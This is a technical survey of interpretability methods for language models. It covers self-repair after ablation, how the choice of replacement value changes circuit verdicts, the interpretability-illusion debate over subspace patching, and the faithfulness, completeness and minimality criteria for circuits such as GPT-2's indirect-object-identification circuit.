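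*Self-repair* is the general term for later components offsetting part of an ablation's effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. Its direct effect was how much its output added to the logit of the model's top answer. Its ablation effect was how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

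McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would do, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. On individual prompts, they saw that after they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which had been reducing the top answer's logit, also reduced it less.

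The model developed backups even though it was trained without *dropout*, a technique that randomly silences parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a compensation of about 70% from this work, so ablating a component that contributes 1 would show an effect of only 0.3. They point out that an effect of this size is usually still visible.

In Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, the ablations are smaller and the text is more varied. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and used up to a million tokens of ordinary training data per model. For each head they calculated

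self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

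Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms. One is layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. If S′ is the factor after the ablation and the head is in the last layer, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

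If a logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output. On the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, normalisation made up for about 30% of that effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because the ratios varied so much that they had to cap them.

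The other mechanism is *anti-erasure*. Some late neurons partly cancel what earlier heads have written, so removing a head also removes the cancellation. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, but different neurons did this on different prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens.

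Because of this variety, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. They were less worried about its effect on the search for circuits, because a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely makes an important component look unimportant. This argument is weaker for a narrow task such as IOI, where removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 11%.

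### Is compensation a fixed opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network, roughly in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so no component has to switch on.

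A single ablation cannot test this because it measures the response at only one signal strength. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They used four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which classified statements as true or false. Each statement was paired with one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the output.

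They then set the core to a chosen *dose*, λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the margin between the right and wrong answers, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and γ is the strength of its coupling to the core. A component with a positive γ is a *relay*, and one with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, since it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. For example, one counterweight neuron in Gemma lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model but raised it by 0.47 when the core had the opposite value.

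Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 fitted the account, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Coupling strength also correlated with how well the core's output direction matched the later component's input weights, as expected if the connection is a standing one.

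They repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads fitted, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was a *copy-suppression* head, which lowers the logit of whatever the model is about to predict.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, because a component that switched on only after the signal had gone would stay flat at first and then rise, and most of these components did not. It is weaker evidence that the response is linear. A component needed a slope reliably different from zero to count among the 68, but it did not need to fit a line closely. Quadratic curves also predicted the responses at doses of 0.5 and −0.5 better than lines did, with a total squared error, in units of measurement error, of 1,188 compared with 7,501. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their test does not favour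 a line over other smooth curves, and they found that the response levels off beyond λ = −1.

The sample was also selective, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The figure of 68 of 81 is therefore not an estimate of how common counterweights are in the models as a whole.

"Opposition" does not describe every counterweight, either. A component with an own contribution of 0.3 and a γ of −0.1 adds 0.2 to the margin in the intact model and 0.3 at the midpoint. It compensates when the signal weakens, but it supports the right answer in both cases. The backup name movers may be like this as a group, since Gong and colleagues found that they already contributed 0.57 before any ablation.

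Rushing and Nanda attribute a substantial part of self-repair to normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the change in a component's contribution, but only for swaps, which replace the core's signal with an opposite one. They say that this result does not carry over to deletion and does not contradict the earlier finding. Deletion usually makes the residual stream smaller, which a swap need not do. The 4.5% figure comes from only three neurons, each in a different model, with 50 pairs of statements per model.

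Their account therefore explains well one kind of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda had already observed in anti-erasure neurons. It has not shown that normalisation is unimportant in ordinary ablations, so the case for a single mechanism remains incomplete. Every compensating response is "fixed" in the sense that a trained network's weights don't change during a run. The more informative claim is that the size of the response can be predicted from the intact network, but so far the weights predict only roughly which couplings are stronger.

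In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of repair in the same experiment. They again used the IOI task, and set to zero ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 logits by suppressing the right name less, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, and normalisation supplied 0.14.

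The copy-suppression heads had been subtracting 0.41 logits before the ablation, so their share closely fits Ahmad and colleagues' account. The 0.51 could support either side because it is a net figure, combining components that began to help more with components that merely opposed the answer less.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models on the same task, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for about 0.55 logits, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than before. In the largest, with 12 billion, it made up for only about 0.12, so the logit difference fell by about three quarters of the contribution removed.

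## How the replacement value decides the verdict

In the four-part example, removing A eliminates 3.5%, half or all of the behaviour score, depending on what replaces it. D is indispensable under one replacement and makes no difference under the others.

| Replacement value | Score without A | Share lost | Score without D | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.964 | 3.5% | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 0.964 | 3.5% | 0.9993 | 0% |
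| Value on a random input | 0.4997 | 50% | 0.9993 | 0% |
| Value on the opposite input | 0 | 100% | 0.9993 | 0% |

A is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, so its mean is 0 and its scores in the first two rows are the same. A random input gives A the same value half of the time, which leaves the output unchanged. Otherwise A and B cancel and the output is 0, so the average score is half of 0.9993. With the opposite input, A and B cancel every time. D is 1 on every input, so its mean and its value on any other input are also 1, and only replacing it with zero changes its value.

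These replacements test different claims. Replacing a component's output with zero tests whether the network needs any output from it. Replacing it with the mean tests whether the network needs that output to vary with the input. Using a value from a random input shows what happens when the component's output is typical but unrelated to the present input. Using a value from the opposite input shows whether the component carries the difference between the two inputs through to the network's output. "D is necessary" is therefore true if it means the network needs D's output, but false if it means the network needs information from D.

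The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose the network also handles other tasks, which make up half of all inputs, and D is 0 on those. D's mean over all inputs is then 0.5, and replacing D with that value halves the score on the original task. Replacing D with its mean over the original task's inputs still leaves the score unchanged.

### Missing information and misleading values

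Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input that later layers would have used. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The replacement value may fit some other input, so that the network responds as if it had received that input, or it may conflict with the remaining components and put later layers into a state that never occurred in training.

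They give the example of a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information is missing, the classifier does best by giving each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite. Similarly, in the four-part example, setting both A and B to zero lowers the score to 0, while giving both their opposite values lowers it to −0.9993 because the output then always has the wrong sign.

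Researchers often describe misleading values as taking the network "off distribution", meaning into states that its ordinary inputs never produce. Li and Janson consider this description imprecise. The components of a network almost determine one another, so changing any one of them nearly always creates a combination that never occurs. A = 0 with B = 1 is such a combination, yet it lowers performance by only 3.5%. Conversely, swapping A, B and C together produces exactly the state that belongs to the opposite input, and the output is wrong every time. Whether a value is misleading depends on how later layers respond to the new state, and an unusual state is only a warning sign.

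### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact network's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over inputs.

One argument starts from how well the network could do without the component's information. If two replacements both remove all of that information but one does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The replacement that does the least damage therefore gives the best estimate of the damage from deletion alone.

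No replacement chosen independently of the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. A randomly drawn replacement has an average loss equal to the average of g over the values drawn, which can't be lower than the minimum of g. In the four-part example, fixing A at either +1 or −1 reduces the score by 50%, so drawing one of them at random does too. Fixing A at 0 reduces it by only 3.5%. With squared error as the loss, the best constants are 0 for A and 1 for D, which are also their means.

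The two methods always agree if the loss is squared error and the rest of the network is linear. Otherwise, they can differ widely. Suppose a neuron's value is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, and a later component switches on whenever that value exceeds 0.5. Replacing the value with its mean, 1, would switch the later component on for every input, which is wrong for 90% of them. Replacing it with 0 would be wrong for only 10%.

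Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small by ablating each attention head and MLP block on the IOI task. They took the counterfactual values from the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement value | Damage under optimal ablation, as a share of the damage under this replacement (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
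| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimised constant | 100% | 0.907 |

If this argument is right, spoofing caused nearly 90% of the damage from zeroing the median component. Counterfactual values come closest to the optimised constant, presumably because a closely matched sentence creates few conflicts.

The choice of replacement value also affects the lowest loss a circuit can reach. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, that loss was 32% lower with optimised constants than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with values from random inputs.

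In another experiment, Li and Janson hid the subject of a factual prompt from GPT-2 XL, then restored a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. With random noise hiding the subject, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimised constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The constant makes the important layers stand out more clearly, but there is no independent evidence of where the model retrieves these facts, so this result is not necessarily more accurate.

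The lower losses alone are not evidence for the method, because it chooses the constant to minimise them. A fitted constant can also replace some of the component's contribution. For D, the constant 1 replaces all of it. Li and Janson acknowledge that a circuit with fitted constants may rely on mechanisms that the model did not originally use for the task, although they think this is unlikely when the task is complex. Some spoofing can also remain, since every possible value of a component may convey some information to later layers. Optimal ablation is best understood as a lower limit on the damage from losing a component's information, which is narrower than the damage from losing the component itself.

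### Retesting published circuits

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much the choice of ablation method affects a circuit's reported quality. They reviewed seven earlier studies, which had all used different methods. They then ablated everything outside each of three published circuits and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

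The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had originally kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the test in several ways:

| Choice | Alternatives | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | whole components, or single edges | substantially higher with edges |
| Replacement value | mean, or value on another prompt | lower with another prompt |
| Token positions | only those the circuit specifies, or all | lower when ablating at all positions |
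| Prompts behind the mean | few or many | rises with the number of prompts |
| Prompt format | right name mentioned first or second | higher when it comes second |
| Order of averaging | average the logit differences first, or the percentages | higher when averaging percentages |

Replacing a whole component changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing an edge changes what only one of them receives. The circuit was originally described in terms of edges and token positions, so a test at that level best matches the original hypothesis. But this test gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

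The order of averaging can greatly change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Scores for single IOI prompts varied widely even under one method, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts.

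The second circuit completes argument names in Python docstrings in a four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values of edges, the circuit performed much better with means than with values from another prompt. It performed poorly when they kept it intact only at the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that it is also important at other positions.

The third circuit is part of how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When the replacement values came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the circuit was never right. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the model did about that well when everything was replaced with means. A score below chance is a clear sign of spoofing, since the replacement values carried the wrong sport. This result doesn't contradict the work that found the circuit,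 because the aim there was to locate where recall happens, not to find a complete circuit.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly because a compiler called Tracr generated its weights from a written program. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the tokens' positions in the sequence to an attention head. The network needs this information, but it is the same for every input, so the edge resembles D. Setting the edge to zero breaks the network, while using its value from another input changes nothing.

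Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit when they tested three automatic search methods that relied on values from other inputs, and all three seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues left the edge out of the true circuit and made all three methods work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the "task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". For IOI, they recommend zero as the replacement value for researchers who want to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and the mean for those who only want to know how the model chooses between names.

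This explains why different replacements should give different scores, but it doesn't justify all of the variation. For instance, the number of prompts used to compute a mean should not change what the score measures, so a score that depends on that number is less reliable.

### Agreement and disagreement in later work

More recent studies have found the same sensitivity in other models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits using replacement values from corrupted prompts, then repeated some tests using means. On the Python documentation task, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00 with means, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. The few circuits that still scored well when the replacement changed generally kept most of the network's edges, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when more of the network is ablated.

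The choice of replacement value can also determine whether an effect appears. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs from which they had been extracted than on other bands. This difference was statistically significant in every model when the replacement values came from other inputs, but in none when they were means, and it reversed in two models when they were zeros. They attribute the difference to the replacement values rather than to real specialisation. In their models with at least 410 million parameters, zeroing whole components outside the circuit left an accuracy of 35% to 90%, while zeroing edges left at most 0.5%. Miller and colleagues had found higher scores with edges than with whole components, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

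*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports that one group of attention heads in a Llama model preserved accuracy well when all other heads were set to zero, but removing this group did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. One explanation is that zeroing the other heads stopped some of them from interfering with the task, so the remaining heads could score well without being the mechanism.

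Some findings hold under every replacement tested. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies attention heads that let a model follow examples in which every sum is one too high. Whether these heads were set to zero, to their means or to values specific to each prompt, the model stopped following the pattern and gave the ordinary sums every time.

A better experimental design can also make the result less sensitive to the replacement value. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's backup heads with four replacements. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, they placed a backup above another head 60% to 75% of the time, depending on the replacement. When they used their own method, conditional co-ablation, they did so 94% to 97% of the time. This method compares two measurements that use the same replacement, so some of the error from the replacement may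 cancel out.

There is still no agreed standard for the replacement value. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean values because they give much more complete circuits than activation patching does. This is probably because a patch from a closely matched prompt leaves in place everything the two prompts share. The paper accepts that stricter tests exist and would be much harder for its circuits to pass. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests the same heads with removal and with patches in both directions, and reports how far the results differ, rather than choosing a single standard.

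### Patching a direction through a dormant pathway

Patching a direction raises a further problem, because activations that belong to real inputs can combine into something new. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are its values on the present input and the other input, the patch changes the activations h to

h + (p′ − p)v

Patching along a direction v leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), a popular way to find such directions, trains v until patching along it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

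Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed in this way even if the network doesn't use the direction in its ordinary runs. Their construction has four steps:

1. Take a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output.
2. Take a *dormant* direction at right angles to it, which is the same on both inputs but would affect the output if it changed.
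3. Add the two in equal parts and scale the sum to length 1.
4. Patch along the sum. The disconnected part supplies a difference between the inputs, and the patch moves the activations along both parts, which wakes the dormant one.

In the four-part example, C is disconnected and D is dormant. Suppose X is +1, so C and D are both 1, and the patch comes from X = −1, where C is −1 and D is 1. Patching either alone has no effect on the output. But their sum is 2 on the present input and 0 on the other, so patching along the diagonal between them sets both to 0, and the output falls from 0.9993 to 0. It looks as if this direction carries X to the output, although only A and B do. (The reverse patch sets D to 2 and doubles the output, so the two effects would cancel in an average of the score.)

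Makelov and colleagues use an even simpler network. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the diagonal between the first two units, changes the hidden layer from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third unit.

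Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads in later layers use this information. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributes little. They trained one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, then measured how much patching each direction lowered the logit difference between the correct and wrong names. A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

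| What they patched | Fall in logit difference, MLP | Fall in logit difference, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but its output has only 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on the output. Most of the MLP patch's effect depended on these dimensions, whereas the residual stream patch depended little on its disconnected part (in this case, the part that the name movers' attention does not use). When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction that worked, with an even stronger effect. This is their best evidence, because random weights can't contain a learned mechanism for the task.

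They found a similar pattern in factual recall, where patching one direction in an MLP of GPT-2 XL could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that a common method of editing facts in a model's weights closely resembles patching one direction. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the model stored the fact in the edited layer.

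### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that a network's representations naturally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, and that a direction that includes some of this variation can still be a real part of how the network represents something. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions.

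In their example, the third unit of the simple network plainly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 and the other input is 5, patching the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching the remainder gives 1.8. The remainder keeps 20% of the effect, so the test would class the third unit as illusory.

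This calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expect to make the apparent illusion worse. But here the scaled patch gives 5, the full effect, so the third unit passes. The diagonal that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes with this scaling, because its remainder points in the same direction as the third unit's. Without the scaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. So neither version of the test can identify the illusory direction in this network. This problem is specific to networks with a single output and doesn't apply in the same way to GPT-2's MLP, whose output has 768 entries.

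Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure rather than the discovery of a misleading one. They add that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their original paper. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

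Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only bring in the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patches in the residual stream changed the model's choice in 70% of cases, and patches in the MLP changed it in 4%. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely, partly because of the result with random weights. They also concede that, in their simple network, the distinction between real and illusory directions depends on the choice of axes. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which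 all the information at a token position must pass through, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

### How often hidden pathways matter

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) make the disagreement easier to settle by making the verdict depend on the claim being tested. They show that several common interventions, including DAS and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, often produce activations outside the natural range. This is harmless to many claims if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it undermines a claim about the network's normal mechanism if it activates a hidden pathway.

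In one of their examples, adding the average difference between two classes to an input from class B makes the network assign it to class A. For one of the two class-B inputs, the whole effect comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. The patch shows that this direction can change the answer, but not that the network normally decides this way.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models to test how readily DAS finds them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' ordinary answers. In a task that required choosing between "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways, except when Liu and Chen designed the pathways to keep every neuron within its normal range. In a grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 38%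 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

The distance between a patched activation and its nearest natural neighbour did not help find these cases. In the pronoun task, patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked through the real mechanism. A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal range and see whether the effect disappeared.

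Liu and Chen then applied this test to unmodified models. For ordinary patches and standard DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. They also trained DAS with the most obvious directions excluded, to make it more likely to find hidden pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes depended on such neurons when one main direction and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the grammar task depended on them, although Liu and Chen describe these only as candidates.

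These results suggest that hidden pathways are rare in ordinary patching, which supports Wu and colleagues. But the test detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range. The patches were also all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer illusions, so the results don't show how common the problem is inside MLPs.

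## Faithfulness of circuits

An ablation shows what a network loses without a component. To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually do the reverse. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else, and compare the result with the full network. The closer the two are, the more *faithful* the circuit is. (The word has other meanings elsewhere: a model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and in causal discovery, as Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald explain in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026), a probability distribution is faithful to a causal graph if its conditional independences are exactly those that the graph implies.)

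### Three criteria for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and proposed three criteria for evaluating circuits that are now standard. In their account, the model finds the recipient's name in three steps. One group of attention heads detects that "John" has already occurred. A second group steers the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Including supporting heads, the circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes. It uses each head only at certain token positions, so it covers 1.1% of the pairs of a head and a position.

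Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's mean output over sentences of the same form that contained three different names. The mean preserves grammatical information but not which name occurs twice. They left all the MLPs intact. Removing every MLP after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the circuit is sufficient only when those MLPs are intact.

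Let F(C) be the average logit difference between the two names when only the circuit C is intact, and F(M) the same quantity for the full model. *Faithfulness* requires a small value of

|F(M) − F(C)|

The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit fell short of it by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87%.

A circuit can do well on this measure while omitting a backup, because the backup isn't needed while the rest of the circuit works. *Completeness* therefore compares the circuit and the model after the same damage to both. For every subset K of the circuit,

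|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K. If removing K disables the circuit but not the model, the model must contain something that the circuit lacks.

*Minimality* guards against including components that do nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of its other components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. K can be empty, but a redundant component may have no visible effect until its partners have gone.

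Every component of the IOI circuit had a minimality score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and Wang and colleagues chose K separately for each component to make its effect visible.

Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built up K, the set of removed heads, step by step to find the largest gap. This search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore missing something important, but it was hard to tell what from these sets, since most mixed heads from several classes.

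They also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup name movers or the heads that lower the right answer's logit. Its logit difference was 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it was more faithful. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. The step-by-step search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

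Wang and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism without ablation, so the result doesn't depend on a replacement value. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. This supports the mechanism, although Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

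### The criteria in the four-part example

With zero as the replacement value, the criteria give these results for four candidate circuits:

| Circuit | Score | Share of the full score | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 0.964 | 96.5% | 0.964 | yes |
| B, D | 0.964 | 96.5% | 0.964 | yes |
| A, B, D | 0.9993 | 100% | 0 | yes |
| A, B, C, D | 0.9993 | 100% | 0 | no, because of C |

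The first two circuits are highly faithful, but neither is complete. Deleting A from {A, D} leaves only D, and the score falls to 0. Deleting A from the full network still leaves a score of 0.964, because B does the same job. Deleting B from {B, D} also reduces the score to 0.

A researcher who found {A, D} and stopped at its 96.5% might conclude that A is necessary, or that {A, D} is the mechanism. Both conclusions would be wrong. High faithfulness shows that a set is sufficient under the chosen ablation, which leaves open whether the network needs each member and whether another set would do as well. Only {A, B, D} meets all three criteria. (With means as the replacement values, D would drop out, because its mean is 1.)

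### Normalised scores and values above 1

A gap of 0.46 logits may be large for one task and small for another. *MIB* therefore uses a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it only matches the fully ablated network and 1 if it matches the full network.

The ratio can exceed 1. Suppose the logit difference is 0 with two heads ablated, and that one head adds 3 to it and the other subtracts 1, so the full network's logit difference is 2. A circuit that contains only the first head scores 3/2. Its logit difference favours the right answer by more than the network's does because the circuit omits the head that reduces it.

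In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) reported a faithfulness score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M that processes temporarily ambiguous sentences. One such sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill". Most readers take the bill to be what the politician signed and expect a comma next, but the sentence could also continue with "was". The circuit contained the 65 SAE features with the largest estimated effects on this choice, plus all the features of the earliest layers, which mostly detect particular words.

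The circuit's logit difference was on average 3.48 times the full model's. Hanna and Mueller think this is probably because their search missed many features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the ratio approached 1 slowly and unevenly, and it took many hundreds of features to get close. They also averaged the ratios of individual sentences, which may have inflated the result, as it did for the IOI circuit.

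For a second type of sentence, a circuit of 155 features scored only 0.20. Hanna and Mueller treat both scores as signs that the circuits lack important features, and claim to have analysed only the most influential features.

How bad a score above 1 is depends on the purpose of the circuit. *MIB* distinguishes two goals that researchers had both called faithfulness: finding the components that improve performance, and finding every component that affects it, including the harmful ones. It gives each goal its own measure, based on how f changes with k, the proportion of the network's connections that the circuit keeps:

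CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where k runs from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is better when higher. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is best at 0. A circuit with a score of 1.5 raises the CPR, but counts as an error of 0.5 in the CMD. In practice, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and estimates the areas from these points.

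Redundancy can also make these measures less sensitive to ranking errors. Suppose a method ranks the components of the four-part example in the order D, A, B, C. As the circuit grows, f is 0, 0.965, 1 and 1, and the CMD is 0.384. If the method wrongly ranks C above B, the CMD rises only to 0.393, because B adds little once A is present. The best and worst possible values of either measure are also hard to predict for a real network. The benchmark therefore includes a model trained to use a known circuit for IOI, so that researchers can check directly whether a method found the right connections.

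### Causal scrubbing

Running a circuit in isolation tests where a mechanism is, but doesn't test an explanation of what each component does. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed a test for such explanations in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

Causal scrubbing is based on the idea that an explanation implies which activations are interchangeable. If a head only signals that some name has occurred twice, its value on one sentence should be replaceable by its value on any other sentence with a repeated name. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, its value can be taken from any input. Causal scrubbing makes the replacements that are consistent with the explanation and checks whether the model's behaviour is preserved.

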